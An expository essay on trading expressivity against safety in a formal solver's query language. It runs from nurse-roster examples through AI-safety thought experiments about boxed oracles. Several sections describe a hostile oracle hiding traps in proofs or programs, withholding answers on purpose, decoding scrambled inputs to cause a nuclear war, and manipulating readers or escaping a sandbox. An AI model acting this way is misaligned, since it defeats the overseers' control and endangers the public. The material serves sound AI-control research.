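# Expressivity versus safety in restricting the query language of a formal solver

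## What a formal solver is and how its query language limits it

A formal solver is a program that takes a problem stated in an exact language and searches for a solution, such as a proof, a plan, a schedule or a set of values. That language is called its query language, and it is also used to state any objective the solver has to maximise or minimise. A solver can answer only what its query language can state. A narrow language leaves few ways to misstate a request, and its queries are short enough to read through, but it cannot express many useful requests. A broader language can express them, but it also allows mistranslations, loopholes and unintended objectives.

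Most people who want something from a solver cannot write the query. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on joining solvers to language models, Szeider (2026) gives the example that hardly anybody who asks for a fair timetable can write constraints that capture what "fair" means. A translator, who may be a person or an AI model, turns the request from ordinary language into the query language. The solver then returns an answer, and in some arrangements a separate and usually much simpler program, called a checker, verifies it.

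*ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) describes a recent version of this arrangement. A language model writes a scheduling or planning problem in a small formal grammar, and ordinary code without AI converts the result into input for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Only the first step requires judgment. AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind (2024), similarly uses one network to translate problems into formal statements and another to search for proofs.

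A checker tests whether the answer fits the query, but not whether the query matches the original request. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, has a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks every proof. According to *AIProver* (2026), the kernel certifies only that the formal text obeys Lean's rules, and a separate judge has to decide whether the text follows the original. A formal statement is a faithful translation if it means what the person asking meant, which requires more than being well formed. A request may have several faithful translations. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does not look for one authoritative version, because ordinary language is ambiguous, and *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) measures a formal statement against the whole range of versions that competent mathematicians would accept. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale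 Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) go phrase by phrase and write out the assumptions behind each reading.

### Solvers that know nothing about people

Some of the interest in narrow languages comes from research on the safety of very capable AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that its reasoning stays within those subjects. Hubinger argues that without complex models of human behaviour, the system would be far less able to trick people. A solver of this sort is human-blind, meaning that it has been given no data about people and has no concepts for describing them.

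Kumar and Garrabrant made the fuller case in a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, and reviewers who find the design convincing. If the system models what people approve of, the design may be good, or it may merely appeal to the reviewers. If the system has no such model, the reviewers' approval is better evidence that the design is good, because the system could not have aimed for that approval. They also worry about ordinary bugs, because a faulty system that understands human psychology well can fail in worse ways, such as by manipulating people.

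The protection is partial. Reviewers who reject flawed designs and debug the system until one passes still select for designs that get past them, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker. Hubinger points out that a model confined to its own field could still build other models that are not confined. People who supervise a model's reasoning also give it evidence about what people look for, so strict human-blindness rules out some supervision. Human-blindness is also not the usual practice today. For example, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), which proves theorems in Lean, runs on Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent.

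Human-blindness also makes queries harder to write. A human-blind solver cannot fill a gap in a request by guessing what the person wanted, so the query has to contain everything that matters. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, and say that either people or systems that do not model people must first convert useful tasks into well-specified tasks that do not depend on humans. They add that explicit specifications usually leave out things we care about. A language model that does the conversion, as in *ASTOR*, does not meet their condition, because it learned from human writing. The query can also give the solver information about people, since even an abstract puzzle carries traces of the people who set it. The query language therefore must let people state what they want without letting the solver learn what people are like.

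### A hospital roster in four kinds of statement

A ward manager has to staff Monday and Tuesday with four nurses: Ana, who is senior, and Ben, Carla and Dev. Each day shift takes two nurses and each night shift takes one. Nobody may work two shifts in a row. A shift costs 300 euros if Ana works it and 200 if one of the others does, and the manager wants the cheapest roster. In a very small query language the request looks like this:

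```
need MonDay 2
need MonNight 1
need TueDay 2
need TueNight 1
apart MonDay MonNight
apart MonNight TueDay
apart TueDay TueNight
pay Ana 300
pay Ben 200
pay Carla 200
pay Dev 200
```

A `need` line fixes how many nurses work a shift. An `apart` line bars any nurse from working both shifts it names. A `pay` line sets the pay for each shift a nurse works. The only other kind of statement, `off`, bars one nurse from one shift, as in `off Ben TueDay`. The solver returns a roster that meets all the limits at the lowest total pay.

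Four nurses and four shifts make sixteen yes-or-no decisions, so there are 65,536 possible rosters, of which 72 respect the limits. Each roster has six places to fill at 200 euros or more each, so none can cost less than 1,200 euros, and a roster at that price cannot include Ana. One of the other three nurses must work Monday night, and that nurse can work neither day shift. The remaining two must therefore work both days, which leaves Tuesday night to the Monday-night nurse. Exactly three rosters cost 1,200 euros, with Ben, Carla or Dev working both nights. A checker can confirm any of them by counting the nurses on each shift, looking for consecutive shifts and multiplying six by 200.

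A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer. Every question in the roster language is decidable, since a program can check all 65,536 rosters. Languages that can describe arbitrary computations don't have that guarantee. Some solvers accept much more than the roster language and still work automatically on many problems. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes logical formulas that also mention numbers, strings or sets. Z3, one of the solvers that Szeider's software makes available to language models, is an SMT solver.

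The expressive power of a language is the range of problems it can state, regardless of how briefly it states them. A new statement `rest`, short for the three `apart` lines, would shorten the query but add no expressive power. Goel and colleagues determined the exact expressive power of their own grammar by proving that every well-formed query describes a problem in a certain class of optimisation problems, and that every problem in that class has a query.

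A query language can express more than its vocabulary suggests, because a problem it has no words for can sometimes be encoded, or restated using the constructs it does have. For example, the roster language has no construct for sharing the nights, but the line `apart MonNight TueNight` stops anyone from working both. The cheapest roster then costs 1,300 euros, because Ana has to come in for one shift.

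Other requests have no such encoding. The manager may want Ben and Carla, who quarrel, never to share a shift. The language can only limit headcounts or one nurse's own shifts, and any such limit that keeps the two apart also forbids some rosters in which they never meet. The manager may want the nights spread as evenly as circumstances allow. The extra `apart` line makes an even spread an absolute rule, so if Ana falls ill, no roster is allowed, although the manager wanted the best one still possible. Or the manager may want the roster least likely to make anyone resign, but the language has no term for tiredness, grievance or resignation.

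*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling model of about 100 logical rules for a Japanese hospital with about 760 nurses. The model has hard limits, which a roster must meet, and ranked soft limits, which it should meet as far as possible. The hard limits include bans on pairing certain nurses, and the soft limits include an even distribution of workload, which the developers added after nurses complained.

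### Three ways to the same bad roster

Suppose Carla is scheduled for both nights, week after week. This could happen because the request was translated unfaithfully, because a harmful request was translated faithfully, or because the solver picked a bad solution from those the query allowed.

Translation into the query language can change the manager's meaning without causing an error. The manager remarks, "If we are stuck, Carla has offered to cover the nights." The language has no "if", so the translator drops the condition and writes six `off` lines that bar Ana, Ben and Dev from both nights. The query is well formed, the solver finds the cheapest roster that satisfies it, and the checker passes the result. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a language model wrote optimisation models, code that ran but violated the intent of the problem was more common than code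 that failed outright. It was also harder to repair: three rounds of self-review fixed 66.7% of the outright failures and 21.4% of the silent ones. According to *OptArgus* (2026), one typical silent error is to confuse requirements with preferences.

A request in English can support more than one formal translation, so even a careful translator has to make choices. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a nurse must work at least two eight-hour shifts, strongly prefers Monday and Tuesday, and slightly prefers Thursday, while the manager wants to keep her hours down. She works Monday and Tuesday if the translator gives the preferences modest numerical weights and adds them to the hours, but she also works Thursday if the translator ranks every preference above the hours.

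Sometimes the person asking does not know all of their requirements in advance. The head nurses at Yamanashi recognised many of theirs only when a generated schedule broke them. The developers revised the model in cycles over about a year, and Nabeshima and colleagues still describe it as "inherently incomplete". In the small roster, the manager might remember that the ward needs a senior nurse only after noticing that Ana is never on duty.

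Now suppose that Carla has reported a medication error and the manager wants her to resign. The manager asks for Carla to have both nights, and the translator writes the same six `off` lines as before, this time faithfully. The two queries are identical, so inspecting the query cannot show whether it came from a mistake or from malice. Checking whether a translation is faithful requires comparing the query with the request, which is not in the file. A human-blind solver gives no protection here because it does not represent retaliation.

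In the remaining case, nobody mentions Carla. Slack is the freedom a solver has when several answers satisfy the question as stated. The original eleven lines leave some slack because three rosters tie at 1,200 euros. A solver that breaks the tie the same way every week may always put Carla on nights. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, found this behaviour in commercial software. Their example is a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can admit the twins and any one of the others, or the three others. Under default settings, Gurobi and its competitor CPLEX always chose the three others, regardless of the order in which the researchers entered the variables. A lottery that chose the three others 40% of the time, and each of the three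 combinations with the twins 20% of the time, would give every child a 60% chance of a place.

Slack can also produce answers that look odd to anyone who knows the purpose of the question. One of Goel and colleagues' test problems divides 29 days of conservation work among four tasks, and the most important preference is that erosion control and wetland repair together receive at least 21 days. Gurobi gave wetland repair 26 days and each other task one. Under the stated criteria, this is as good as giving erosion control 11 days, wetland repair 10 and the other two tasks four each.

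These ties were a by-product of the solver's internal routine. A highly capable AI solver with its own aims could deliberately use the same freedom. Human-blindness helps against this because a solver needs some model of the reader to choose among tied answers for their effect on the reader.

A narrower language can, in principle, reduce unfaithful translation, because it allows fewer wrong queries and makes each query easier to read back. If `off` were removed from the roster language, the careless translator could no longer write those six lines. But a translator who meets a request that the language cannot express may force it into the nearest query that it can, and only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

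Restricting the query language blocks a harmful request only if the remaining language can't express it. Removing `off` also stops the vindictive manager, because `pay` sets one price for all of a nurse's shifts, so no choice of prices can make Carla's nights cheaper than her days. But if the language let pay vary by shift, the manager could make the same request by entering a falsely low price for Carla's nights. Removing `off` blocks an honest request as well, because Ben can no longer have Tuesday off for a funeral.

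Slack does not shrink, because the same three rosters still tie at 1,200 euros. A manager who notices that Carla has worked a run of nights can no longer use the one statement that would have excused her from the next.

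## Thought experiments about a machine that answers only precise questions

Removing statements from a query language still leaves a solver free to choose among tied answers. Another approach is to ask only questions with one right answer and let the machine output only that answer. Writers on AI safety have explored this approach through imaginary machines far more capable than their users and possibly hostile to them. These range from a machine that reports a single bit about a theorem to one that predicts what a person would decide after centuries of thought, even though its query language is purely mathematical.

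### One bit about a theorem chosen in advance

In the mid-2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a dialogue about a machine he called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms for mathematics.

One character, Alice, thinks an AI that only answers questions must be safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that it is safe only if its builders manage to give it the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to specify. Alice then adds barriers instead of relying on the machine's goals. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob points out that currents inside the computer affect the radio waves. She runs the AI inside three layers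 of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, and Bob says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She tells it nothing about people, and he says it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits each answer to a few bits. Bob notes that the timing of an answer also carries information, so she fixes the timing.

A few bits can still matter if the question is important enough. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world past the dangers of advanced AI. Bob objects that nobody could check the reply, and that a hostile machine could name the policy that favours some later hostile AI. In Alice's final design, people fix a theorem in advance, the machine searches for a proof in ZF, and a separate program verifies the proof. The verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob accepts that this complete system might work.

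The design works because it leaves the machine almost nothing to decide. The machine cannot make the verifier print 1 for an unproved theorem unless the verifier has a bug, and it cannot hide a message in the proof because nobody reads the proof. It can only withhold a proof that it has found, so a 0 may mean that the theorem is false, unprovable in ZF or too hard, or that the machine withheld a proof.

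Bob complains that the system is now useless. Alice proposes to ask whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He wants an achievement large enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, and he thinks progress in mathematics only adds to a big pool of useful contributions. He also says that his own field rarely knows exactly which theorem it wants to prove, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. If MIRI had owned the box all along, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's research would be ahead by only a week or a month.

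Alice then proposes letting the machine suggest theorems, for example by outlining a design for an AI and proving something about it. Bob worries that the machine would hide a trap in the design. A valid proof guarantees only the property stated in the theorem, so a machine that chooses both the design and the property can choose a property that doesn't rule out the trap.

The query language adds very little safety to Alice's system, since ZF can state nearly all of mathematics. The safety comes mainly from the one-bit answer, the requirement of a proof, and the rule that people choose the theorem. When the machine suggests theorems, it helps choose its own queries.

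### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It states where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers follow their expected distribution very closely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note about the work. Alpöge writes that he steered the project towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

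The checking worked much like Alice's verifier. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean certified the result within a day, using several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also ran the checks on an inert export, so that any malicious code in the original files could do no harm. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's standard library. Lean's rules differ slightly from those of ZF, but for practical purposes the result is the same as Alice getting a 1.

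By itself, that 1 would have been of some use to number theorists and little use to anyone else. Petar Boyvalenkov, who directs the mathematics institute of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, explained why in Vesti.bg's interview *Може ли AI да разбие криптирането*. Hundreds of results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis are now unconditional theorems. But he expects no direct practical consequences, because everyone had long worked as if the hypothesis were true. Alice's oracle would not have revealed the ideas of the proof, which he says are the real new value.

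Publishing the proof has not yet spread its ideas either. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that he did not yet understand why the result is true and still had to work that out. He can try to do so because the proof has been published.

A one-bit answer can also hide unintended discoveries. When Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but produced a different new theorem. Alice's oracle would have printed 0, and nobody would have learned of that theorem.

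So the event mostly supports Bob. The question he dismissed as useless now has an answer, and the answer alone has not made the world safer from AI. His weaker claim is that mathematical progress amounts to one more contribution to a pool. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, which is a large contribution. Yudkowsky himself reacted to the Riemann proof with alarm. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he writes that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. On that view, a machine that answers only testable questions could be very useful to its owners, and dangerous for the same reason.

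A harmless question also does not limit what the machine does to answer it. Understanding AI describes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. No choice of query language can prevent that, so the barriers in Alice's design, such as the sealed chamber, have to.

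### Questions with many right answers

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a LessWrong post, tries to keep the safety of Alice's oracle while getting more out of each run. It separates the danger that an AI breaks out of its sandbox, for example by exploiting a hardware bug, from the danger that it causes harm through the answers it is allowed to give. The post treats the first danger as an extremely hard engineering problem and assumes it away. The second danger exists because the AI has slack in how it answers, so the post looks for questions with only one right answer that people can check.

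Its first machine is close to Yudkowsky's. The AI looks for a proof or disproof of a given statement, a program checks the result, and the outside world learns only "proved true", "proved false" or "gave up". If the axioms are consistent, the AI cannot choose between "true" and "false", but it can pretend to give up. The operators therefore shut it down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. If it is asked a hundred questions and could answer them all, it can stay silent at most once, which allows 101 different patterns and conveys less than seven bits. The rule is hard to apply in practice because people cannot tell an honest failure from a deliberate one and do not know in advance which statements the machine can settle. The post itself criticizes running a superhuman AI for at most one bit at a time as far too inefficient.

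The second machine returns full solutions to FNP problems, which are search problems whose solutions a program can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is finding the prime factors of a number, which also has a unique answer. Some FNP problems are complete, meaning that every other problem in the class can be restated in their terms. A complete problem whose answers were always unique would be ideal, but the post identifies none.

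Adding a rule for ties is an easy way to make an answer unique. The hospital manager could ask for whichever of the cheapest rosters comes first in alphabetical order. But this makes the checker's job harder, because it must also confirm that no earlier roster costs the same. That check is quick with 65,536 rosters but may be infeasible in a large problem.

Slack can be dangerous when the answer is a program. In the post's example, someone asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it sorts correctly. The AI supplies a program that sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war. The proof is valid because the specification covered only the sorting. Proofs have slack too. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Two proofs of the same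 theorem can thus differ in length by a factor of more than 200, which leaves a solver plenty of room for material the theorem does not need.

Since the post cannot remove the slack, it tries to stop the AI from using it. It translates every question into a problem about graphs (networks of nodes and links) and randomly renames the nodes before the AI sees them. In the roster example, if Ana is away, Ben, Carla and Dev must fill six places: two on each day shift and one on each night shift. Each place becomes a node, and two places are linked if the same nurse cannot fill both, which gives six nodes and eight links. A second graph is a triangle with one corner for each nurse. Any map from the places to the corners that sends linked places to different corners gives a roster. There are twelve such maps, but they give only the three rosters found earlier, because swapping the two places on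 a day shift doesn't change the roster.

The AI sees only a six-node graph and a triangle with arbitrarily numbered corners. It can pick any of the twelve maps, but it cannot tell which corner represents Carla. However it breaks ties, each nurse has a one-in-three chance of getting both nights.

This works so well because the three nurses are interchangeable. Renaming the nodes hides their labels and leaves every link in place, so a nurse with unusual restrictions would stand out by the pattern of her links. (The post actually defines its graph problem as a one-to-one matching that preserves all links and all gaps. Nobody has shown that this stricter problem can encode every other FNP problem, whereas the looser maps used for the roster can.)

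A large question can therefore contain recognisable facts about the world, and the post bases its own counterexample on this. In the counterexample, many questions include all of Wikipedia in their description. The AI notices the same structure in many graphs, decodes it, and finds an article about itself that mentions a common test problem. It waits until that problem comes up, works out how the nodes were renamed, and constructs a solution that will start a nuclear war once the operators restore the original names. The post does not estimate how likely this is.

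Drexler (2015) proposed part of the remedy before the post, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He noted that tasks can carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and suggested restarting the solver from a saved state so that it keeps nothing from one task to the next. A solver restarted after each graph cannot detect that a structure recurs across graphs. But restarting does not help if a single question contains enough information to be decoded without the others.

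A commenter on the post concluded that scrambling is rather pointless once the AI knows enough to predict the original problem, and people must then hope it does not care. This commenter would prefer an AI that only wants to find the simplest proof and is indifferent to the future, but thought one would be hard to obtain. Another commenter asked why anyone would build a solver that looks for ways to do harm, and argued that people must solve the alignment problem before they can build a safe superintelligent FNP solver.

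Even if the scrambling worked, somebody would have to write the formal specification. The post suggests defining a measure of closeness between English text and formal specifications, and asking the solver for a specification that scores above some threshold. That would make translation an FNP problem too, but the solver could return any specification that scores above the threshold, including one that exploits flaws in the measure.

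### Any question that a program can score

The box in another LessWrong post, *Asking Precise Questions*, accepts a far wider range of questions. It is as capable as a million Einsteins cooperating for a century on each question. The user supplies any scoring program, and the box looks for an input that scores as well as possible. A scientist can't ask it to "analyze the result of this experiment", but can ask for the ten parameter settings that best explain the data. Similarly, the box can look for a program that beats a particular Go opponent with a nine-stone handicap, but not for one that simply plays Go well.

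Several requests that the little roster language could not handle are easy to state here. Let the score of a legal roster be minus its cost in euros, with 500 points off if one nurse works both nights and 10,000 off for each shift that Ben and Carla work together. With all four nurses available, the best roster, which scores −1,300, has Ana working one shift, two nurses splitting the nights, and Ben and Carla never working together. If Ana is ill, the best score falls to −1,700, but the box still returns a roster, whereas the extra `apart` line would have left it with none.

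A query language this broad gives less help to the manager who wanted the roster least likely to make anyone resign. A scoring program can return the probability of a resignation, but someone has to write it. The language no longer excludes anything people could define by a computation, so the limit on what they can ask is their own ability to write the scoring program.

Commenters on the post tested that limit. Their most successful questions were about computation. One asked for a fast algorithm for all problems with quickly checkable answers, if such an algorithm exists, and otherwise for a small, fast program that finds short proofs of a list of important theorems. A commenter replied that this would at best yield a weaker copy of the box, and that the copy's proofs might be incomprehensible. Understanding a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, might be harder than proving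 the hypothesis. The commenter added that people want to advance human mathematics more than they want proofs of hard theorems. Mathematicians are in much the same position with Alpöge's 17 million lines.

Questions about the physical world were harder. One commenter listed protein folding and plasma containment as problems such an optimiser could solve. Someone replying doubted that people could yet describe the relevant physics well enough to state the main problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology precisely, but accepted that the box would speed up many subproblems. Translation between human languages led to a similar dispute. METEOR, an existing program that scores translations, makes the request precise, but other commenters replied that it is an imperfect stand-in for what people mean by translating a pun or a poem. They also worried about what a hostile AI might embed in text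 that many people would read.

The most ambitious suggestion was to write a comprehensive measure of one's quality of life and ask for the steps that maximise it. This would require a description of the person and the actions open to them, and a measure that remains good when something optimises it blindly. The commenter who proposed it thought the box could work out the description, but agreed that the measure alone would be very hard to write.

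Exact questions can also have worthless answers. One commenter asked for the shortest program that could do three tasks, one of which was to settle P versus NP, an open problem about computation. A reply pointed out that a very short program could settle the problem, but only very slowly, and that if the request also set a time limit, the shortest program might print a stored proof. The shortest program for a sufficiently complex task may also be impossible to identify, because some shorter candidates run forever and nobody can prove that they do.

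The post also considers whether a user with unlimited questions could use early answers to help formalise vaguer aims later. The manager could first ask for a short program that predicts resignations from the hospital's records, and then use that program to score rosters. The second question would be precise and concern resignation, without the manager having to define what causes it. But the box would now have data about people, and it would favour rosters that exploit any error in the program's predictions.

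### Human judgment written as mathematics

In *Safe AI from question-answering*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether a box that answers yes-or-no questions could run an AI system that acts on its user's values. He assumes that the box never does predictably worse than some reference human, meaning that there is no collection of questions on which one would expect the human to be right more often. He also assumes that the box's language is at least as expressive as mathematical notation. The weakest box that fits the second assumption takes a mathematical statement and returns a probability that the statement is true.

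Each time the AI must choose between two actions, 0 and 1, it asks the box which one the user would think best after considering the situation at great length. It takes the action that is more likely to be the user's choice. Since any message can be written in binary, a long series of such choices can produce any behaviour. The remaining problem is how to express the question to a box that can answer only mathematical questions.

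Christiano first defines the user as a function from inputs to outputs, specified by recorded examples of the user's behaviour and a rule for learning a function from them. The rule might select the shortest program that reproduces the examples. The search for this program doesn't have to be feasible, because a definition can be exact even if no computer could ever evaluate it.

The second step is to define long consideration. Christiano specifies a simple simulated environment that exchanges messages with the function. In it the hypothetical user can study, grow smarter, found new sciences, simulate a whole civilisation and trace the consequences of each action. The third step is to make the process end with the output 0 or 1. Put together, the question has this form:

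```
D  = the recorded examples, as a list of numbers
h  = the function that the learning rule selects from D
E  = the program for the simulated environment
x  = the AI's present situation, as a number

E starts with x. Each output of E goes to h, and each reply of h goes back to E, until h gives a final 0 or 1.

Statement put to the box: the final reply is 1.
```

Every term in the statement refers to a number, a function or a program, yet the statement is about what one person would want. A ban on words for people, wishes or good outcomes, meant to keep the box away from human affairs, would therefore allow this question. The human content enters through D, so the box cannot answer the question without using information about people.

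Christiano had developed the idea earlier as a goal for an AI to pursue. His blog post *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) gave an exact version of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying a process that would work out the right values instead of listing them. A simulated human with access to powerful resources deliberates and settles on values, which the AI then adopts. Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. *Indirect decision theory* applies the same approach to actions instead of worlds. It defines the value of an action as how good the person would judge it after reflection, which leaves even the theory of how to choose under uncertainty to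 the imagined deliberation.

### Why no other use of the box does better

Christiano proves that his design makes the best use of whatever box is available. Let A be the AI described above and B any other AI. If the user, after deliberation, would judge the expected outcome of running B to be better than that of running A, then B can generate a collection of questions that it answers correctly more often than A does.

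For the proof, Christiano assumes that the hypothetical user gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, then picks between the two actions at random, with probabilities that differ by as much as the values of their outcomes. If action 1 would lead to an outcome worth 0.58 and action 0 to one worth 0.50, the user picks action 1 with probability 0.54 and action 0 with probability 0.46. An AI that chooses action 1 therefore matches the user's pick 8 percentage points more often than one that chooses action 0, and it also gains 0.08 in value.

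Now suppose that the AI makes n decisions in a row. Let V₀ be the expected value if A makes all of them, V₁ the value if B makes the first and A the rest, and so on up to Vₙ, where B makes them all. At decision t, B's chance of being right exceeds A's by exactly Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. If the two agree, the difference is zero. Adding up the differences gives

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀.

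The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value of running B minus the value of running A. If this difference is positive, B is right more often than A, on average, on a question drawn at random from those B faces. With three decisions and values of 0.50, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.62, B gains 0, 0.08 and 0.04, for a total of 0.12 and an average of 0.04 per question.

If B is the reference human and would have made better decisions than A, then there would be a collection of questions on which the human beats the box, which the first assumption rules out. But the average advantage per question is the total advantage divided by n, so over a million decisions, the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes could correspond to a difference in accuracy of one in a million. The assumption that the box is never predictably worse than a human therefore has to hold very precisely, and ordinary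 testing could not establish that it does.

### Objections to the encoded question

The theorem does not establish whether the deliberation is a good guide to what the user wants. Christiano regards this as the major problem. Nobody can run the deliberation, so nobody can test whether its definition is reasonable. The hypothetical user also lives through experiences quite unlike ordinary life, and may conclude that they are in a simulation and behave erratically. Because the deliberation cannot be run, developers also cannot train the box on examples of the questions that matter. They have to hope that skill at questions with known answers carries over to these.

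The definition of the user can fail even earlier. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) examines rules that select the shortest program consistent with a person's behaviour. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, that program may essentially describe the universe, which reveals nothing about the person in isolation. A similar problem arises if someone with far greater resources is simulating the person. The query would then be well formed but refer to the wrong thing, a mistranslation that no amount of deliberation could repair.

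Other critics have asked whether a solver could make sense of the question, since the process it describes might take more computation than the universe can supply. The standard answer is that the solver doesn't have to run the process. People can form reasonable expectations about what a thoughtful person would conclude, so an AI at least as capable as people can too, perhaps by watching the real user or asking them. This requires the AI to understand the purpose of the definition. An AI with control over physical resources might still decide to run the process, and would then consume enormous amounts of those resources.

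The hypothetical user knows about the AI and might reason about what it will do, so the AI's behaviour could influence the definition of its own goal. One proposed safeguard gives the simulated process no input from the AI and has it ignore the AI while it deliberates. But Christiano considers it an advantage that the user can take the AI's reasoning into account, and a user who becomes wise enough may want to lift this restriction.

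Christiano does not think his objections rule out the proposal. He expects that a failure would probably be harmless, and he considers success more likely than a harmful failure. Still, he sees the objections as a reason to look for methods that train an AI on the same kind of problem it will later face.

Alice's oracle could accept Christiano's question too. The statement that a given computation ends in 1 belongs to ordinary mathematics, and if the computation does end in 1, ZF can prove it. But the proof might have to follow a simulated civilisation step by step, so in practice the oracle would print 0. Christiano's box can answer because it is allowed to guess. As a result, nobody can check its answer, and a hostile box could use the question about two policies exactly as Bob feared. Both machines can take questions in the same language, and only the requirement of a proof makes Alice's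 oracle more restricted.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a reply to the view that theorem provers would not help with AI safety at all, relies on such encodings. Its twenty uses include designing computer chips, working out how an emulated human brain would solve the alignment problem given a million years, and finding an AI that meets a formal definition of alignment. By that definition, an AI is aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world it creates, would agree that it is. A commenter objected that the search might find worlds that only look good to the simulated humans. The reply was that such worlds are rare and appear only under intense optimisation, but a godlike oracle would be optimising intensely when it searched for a world that passes inspection.

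Most of the other commenters doubted that anyone could write the queries. The list assumes an oracle that takes problems stated about as rigorously as in a Mathematical Olympiad and formalises them itself, whereas an ordinary theorem prover needs its input in formal language. Having the oracle formalise the problems makes the list much longer, but it also leaves the interpretation of each question to the machine. In response to these comments, the defence of the list narrowed to two or three uses that would be practical with the systems people build before superhuman AI.

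## Equations and Boolean formulas that can express almost any computation

Christiano's question about a person's considered judgment can be written in a language of numbers, functions and programs, which is broad enough to describe any program. Much more limited languages can express nearly as much. One has only the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and another has only "and", "or" and "not". Theorems from around 1970 show how much people can encode in these languages, and other theorems identify languages in which some encodings are impossible.

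### Whole-number equations

The equation n = (x + 2)(y + 2), where x and y may be 0, 1, 2 and so on, has a solution exactly when n is composite, meaning that n is a product of two smaller numbers. For n = 15, one solution is x = 1 and y = 3, and for n = 13 there is none. Polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers are called Diophantine equations. The query language of a solver that handles only these equations has no term for "composite", but a user can still test whether n is composite by submitting this equation.

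Users can also combine conditions. The equations p = 0 and q = 0 both hold exactly when p² + q² = 0, and at least one of them holds exactly when pq = 0. To ask whether n is composite and also one more than a square, a user writes

(n − (x + 2)(y + 2))² + (n − z² − 1)² = 0.

For n = 10, the values x = 0, y = 3 and z = 3 solve it.

Prime numbers are harder, because a number is prime when the first equation has no solution, and the language has no "not". Even so, a theorem completed in 1970 guarantees that the primes have an equation of their own. Call a set of whole numbers listable if some program prints its members one after another, perhaps forever. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that for every listable set there is a polynomial p with integer coefficients such that

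n is in the set exactly when p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a whole-number solution.

The converse is easy to prove, because a program can try every combination of values for n and the unknowns in turn and print each n for which it finds a solution.

Davis conjectured the theorem in 1949, according to *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024). Davis, Putnam and Robinson first proved it for equations that also allow unknowns in exponents. They still had to express exponentiation using only polynomials, and Robinson had found a sufficient condition for doing so. Davis proposed an equation that would meet this condition if its only solution was trivial. As Matiyasevich (2025) recounts in *Martin Davis*, Robinson replied that the equation "seems to need an infinite amount of good luck", and other mathematicians later found non-trivial solutions. Matiyasevich then constructed the first equation that met Robinson's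 condition.

The theorem turns Alice's oracle into a solver for polynomial equations. A program can print every statement that ZF proves, so for each n, some polynomial equation has a solution exactly when ZF proves statement number n. Christiano's question also becomes an equation if a program can carry out the rule that learns the user's behaviour from examples.

Limiting the degree and number of unknowns need not reduce what the equations can express. Bayer and David (2025) report in *A Formal Proof of Complexity Bounds on Diophantine Equations* that every listable set can be defined by an equation of degree at most 4 with at most 58 unknowns. Their own result is that 11 unknowns are enough if they may be negative, although the degree then rises to about 10⁶³.

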